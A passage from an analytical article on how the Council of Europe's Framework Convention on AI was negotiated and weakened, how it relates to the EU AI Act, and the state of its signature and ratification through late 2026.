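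The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), whose members come from national parliaments, was less satisfied. On 18 April it unanimously approved an opinion in which it welcomed the draft but said that treating the private sector differently "creates a significant loophole", as PACE reported. This is the most accurate of the three readings, because the treaty does reach companies but a reluctant government could use the loophole to do very little. The Assembly asked all member states to close the gap by declaring, when they ratify, that they will apply the Convention fully to private actors. Norway has made that choice, according to Stoyanova.

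## How the Convention was fitted to the EU's AI Act

Euractiv's report of about 1 February 2024 blamed the European Commission as well as Washington for weakening the treaty. The Commission wanted the Convention to match the AI Act. According to Digital Watch's summary, this had led to exemptions for national security, defence and law enforcement that were much broader than the Act's. *Softening Stance*, the reworded copy of the report, adds that the Commission insisted on a match even where a human rights treaty could have gone further without conflicting with EU product safety law. It also has the fullest list of the changes Euractiv found in a text of 26 January. Rewording can easily garble legal detail, so each item needs checking against the December 2023 draft and the text adopted in May 2024.

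The Commission certainly wanted the Convention to match the AI Act. Global Partners Digital (2022) reported that the Commission asked for more time in 2022 to align the zero draft with the Act. In mid-2023 the EEAS described the EU's aim as a treaty "fully compatible" with existing EU law on fundamental rights and with the coming Act. It is much less clear that this aim caused the cuts.

### Why a treaty and a regulation can conflict

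The Convention binds states, setting out principles and leaving each country to choose the laws or other measures that put them into practice. The AI Act binds companies and public authorities directly, with detailed requirements for those who provide AI systems and those who use them. The Act classes software for screening job applicants, such as the supermarket chain's, as high-risk. Its maker has to manage the risks, keep records and design the software so that people can oversee it. The Convention places no duties on the maker, but a country that applies it to companies has to make sure that applicants can get a remedy if the software violates their rights.

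The Commission had a practical reason to resist a treaty stricter than the Act. The Act fully harmonises the rules on selling and using AI systems, so EU countries mostly can't add their own. EU negotiators had reached a political deal on it only in December 2023. If the Convention had required more than the Act, the EU would have had to reopen the Act, pass another law or stay out of the treaty. A weaker treaty avoided this problem because countries may give more protection than the Convention requires.

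So the wish to match the Act can explain why negotiators refused protections that went beyond it, but can't easily explain why they removed protections that the Act contained.

### The January changes, item by item

The December draft was the basis for the final round of talks, and square brackets marked the wording that delegations had not agreed.

| Subject | Draft of 18 December 2023 | Reported text of 26 January 2024 | Adopted Convention |
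|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic processes | Measures that "seek to ensure" protection | Softer wording | Same as December |
| Procedural guarantees | Firm duty | Softer wording | Firm duty |
| Health and environment | Separate article, "environment" in brackets | Removed | No such article |
| Trust in AI systems | Bracketed article | Removed | Short article on reliability and trust |
| Human oversight of decisions | Mention of its importance | Removed | No mention in that article |
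| Research | Three competing options | Excluded, possibly with development | Both excluded, with an exception for risky testing |
| Publishing risk information | Duty "where appropriate" | Removed | No such duty |
| Law enforcement | No exemption | Broad exemption | No exemption |

The soft wording on democracy predates January, since it was already in the Council of Europe's December draft. The National Law Review article, which quotes the wording from the agreed text, describes it as closer to a recommendation than an obligation. That is a little harsh, because a country must still adopt measures, though it does not break the treaty merely because they fail. If a faked video of a candidate swings an election, the government has to show that it had measures aimed at preventing this, but it does not have to guarantee that they work.

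Negotiators either reversed the January change to procedural guarantees, or Euractiv was describing a narrower change. Article 15 of the adopted text requires countries to ensure effective safeguards for people when an AI system significantly affects their human rights. It uses the weaker "seek to" only for telling people that they are dealing with a machine. The December draft had already offered that wording for this clause, so Euractiv may have meant this clause. The December draft also offered "seek to" as possible wording for the duties on accountability and privacy, but the adopted articles do not use it.

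The article on health and the environment disappeared permanently. The treaty still mentions the environment in a provision on public consultation, as does the explanatory report in its language on impact assessments. The Commission's wish to match the treaty to the AI Act does not explain this cut well. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) lists health, safety and the environment among the things the AI Act protects, so the deletion moved the treaty further from the Act.

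The same goes for human oversight, which the Act requires for high-risk systems. This loss was also smaller than it sounds, because in December the article on procedural safeguards only opened by "recognising the importance of human review", with "oversight" as an alternative, and did not separately require anyone to provide it. The adopted Convention still has a general principle of transparency and oversight, and the explanatory report gives human review of decisions as an example of a safeguard.

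The exclusion of research fits Euractiv's argument better. The AI Act leaves out research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Convention leaves out research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Under either text, a company could develop benefit-fraud software on invented claimants without meeting the rules, but the exclusion would not cover a pilot that selected real claimants for investigation. Still, two of the three December options already had a similar exclusion, so matching the AI Act did not require a sudden retreat in January. Euractiv's fear that the early stages of AI systems would have no human rights protection came only partly true, because of the exception for testing.

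The negotiators did not restore the duty to publish information about risks and the steps taken against them. Governments must still require documentation, and authorised bodies must be able to see the relevant information about systems that could significantly affect human rights. People affected by such a system should receive that information "where appropriate and applicable". These provisions don't give journalists or campaign groups any information for comparing how agencies assess their software.

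The surviving versions of Euractiv's report do not mention two other provisions that were weakened or dropped. A bracketed paragraph in the December draft would have required countries to set up mechanisms for a moratorium or ban on AI uses incompatible with human rights. The adopted text only requires them to assess whether they need a moratorium or ban. An article protecting whistleblowers, also in brackets, was dropped. The AI Act bans several uses of AI outright, so aligning the treaty more closely with it would not have weakened the clause on bans either.

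Most of the lasting cuts therefore need another explanation, such as the wish to have the United States and other countries sign. Because government positions are secret, it is impossible to say who asked for each cut. The Council of Europe also does not seem to have published the January text, which makes the cuts harder to trace.

Euractiv's argument is stronger for protections that never got into the treaty. In October 2022, the European Data Protection Supervisor advised the EU to use the Convention to complement the AI Act and to seek bans on AI systems that pose unacceptable risks. In March 2024, just before the last plenary, the same office warned that the draft was so general and largely declarative that countries would apply it differently. This is close to Euractiv's complaint, as summarized by Digital Watch, that the treaty was becoming more like a declaration. The Supervisor's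 2022 advice also shows that an EU institution saw room for the treaty to do more than repeat the Act. The Commission may well have passed up that opportunity, though it would still have had to persuade the Americans.

### Security, defence and the police

In December, delegations considered several proposals on national security. Most would have let countries exempt activities that protect "essential" national security interests, provided that they respected international law, including human rights law. Under the adopted text, a country need not apply the Convention to any activity "related to" protecting its national security interests. This exemption drops the word "essential", but it keeps the condition on international law and adds respect for democratic institutions.

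The AI Act's exemption is narrower than the Convention's in one respect, because it covers only systems placed on the market or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same facial recognition system to the police and to an intelligence service still has to meet the Act's requirements. The Convention's looser wording gives governments more freedom, which supports what Euractiv reported. But the Act's exemption is broader in another respect, because it has no human rights condition attached.

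The Convention's exemption is wider than the Act's, which also weakens the claim about motive. Copying the Act would have produced an exemption about as wide, so something else must explain the difference.

EU governments are a more likely source than the Commission. The 2022 mandate had left national security to them, so the Commission could not negotiate on it.

The American role is harder to establish. One of the December proposals would have preserved any measures that a country "determines are necessary" for its national security. The US writes similar exceptions into its trade agreements, but other governments also favor such clauses, so the similarity does not show who wrote the proposal.

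The Convention's defence exemption repeats a limit in the Council of Europe's founding Statute of 1949, which puts national defence outside the organisation's remit, so it did not depend on the AI Act or American pressure.

Neither the December draft nor the adopted Convention exempts law enforcement. The explanatory report says that the treaty covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and that it covers systems with both security and civilian uses when they serve the civilian ones. Euractiv may have seen a proposal that later failed, or it may have stretched the national security clause to cover the police, but there is no way to tell which without the January text.

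### How the EU plans to meet the Convention

The European Commission holds that the EU has little left to do. Its 2024 proposal for signature called the Convention "fully compatible" with EU law, particularly the AI Act, and expected it to spread European ideas about regulation. On the day of the signing, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that the AI Act was "going global", according to Agence Europe's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe’s Framework Convention*. The two texts do overlap in some respects. They define an AI system in nearly the same way, because both follow the OECD's definition, and both set stricter requirements where the risk is greater.

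The 2025 proposal goes further and states that the EU will implement the Convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. The other laws matter because the Act places its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk, while the Convention covers any AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The European Commission cites EU data protection and anti-discrimination law. For democratic processes, it cites the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and the rules on political advertising.

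Compatibility means only that the EU can follow both texts without breaking either, which is easy when one is as general as the Convention. EU law may still not do everything the treaty requires. The Commission is more careful in its legal analysis than in its slogans, finding that EU law covers the Convention's principles and obligations "to a large extent", but it does not go through the treaty article by article to identify what remains.

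The clearest gap is national security, which the Convention lets countries include or leave out. Under the Commission's plan, only the EU becomes a party, while national security remains the responsibility of each EU country. The 27 governments therefore take on no treaty obligations of their own in this field, which in effect makes the optional exemption complete across the EU. The proposal also bars the Commission from taking a position on national security when the treaty's members meet.

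### Signature, ratification and the wait for three more countries

The dispute over signing powers that Bertuzzi had reported for MLex was settled for this treaty by making the EU the only party. The Council of the European Union (2024) authorised signature on behalf of the EU alone on 28 August, eight days before the ceremony in Vilnius. Governments kept the principle, however, and under the proposal to ratify, the EU must assess the division of powers afresh for any future treaty, including any on AI.

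Another difficulty was the EU's representation in the Conference of the Parties, the body that will oversee the Convention. The EU wants 27 votes there, which the other parties would have to approve by consensus. If they refuse, the Commission has promised to propose that EU countries join the Convention alongside the Union.

The EU signed the Convention on 5 September 2024, as did nine states: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the UK and the US. The European Parliament consented to ratification on 11 March 2026, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions. Its press release, *Parliament backs EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes this as consent to the signature, although the EU had signed eighteen months earlier. Parliament's summary of the vote also presents the treaty as a safeguard for children against manipulative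 chatbots. This goes further than the Convention itself, which only requires countries to take "due account" of children's needs and vulnerabilities.

When the EU ratified in May, it declared that it would apply the Convention's principles and obligations to private companies through the AI Act. Ukraine, which signed in 2025, has chosen the looser option of "other appropriate measures".

By October 2026 the Council of Europe treaty had 21 signatories, including Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Uruguay. Bosnia and Herzegovina became the second to ratify, on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The Council of Europe's list for November showed no further ratifications as of the 27th. The Convention is not yet in force because it needs three more ratifications, at least two of them from Council of Europe members, followed by a wait of at least three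 months. Even if all three came before the end of December, it could not take effect until 1 April 2027.

The EU's decision to join alone makes it harder for the Convention to enter into force. The EU's ratification counts toward the five required, but not toward the three that must come from Council of Europe members. Its 27 countries are not due to ratify separately, which leaves 19 members to supply those three. Fifteen of them have signed, so the threshold is within reach, but most have been slow to ratify.

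Switzerland, whose diplomat chaired the talks, has not yet ratified the Convention. Its government is relying on the Convention for its approach to AI and plans to survey where public authities use the technology and what risks this creates, according to Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026). Switzerland has no AI Act of its own, so it has more to work out than the EU. The US, whose participation shaped much of the bargaining, has signed but not ratified the Convention and so is not bound by it.
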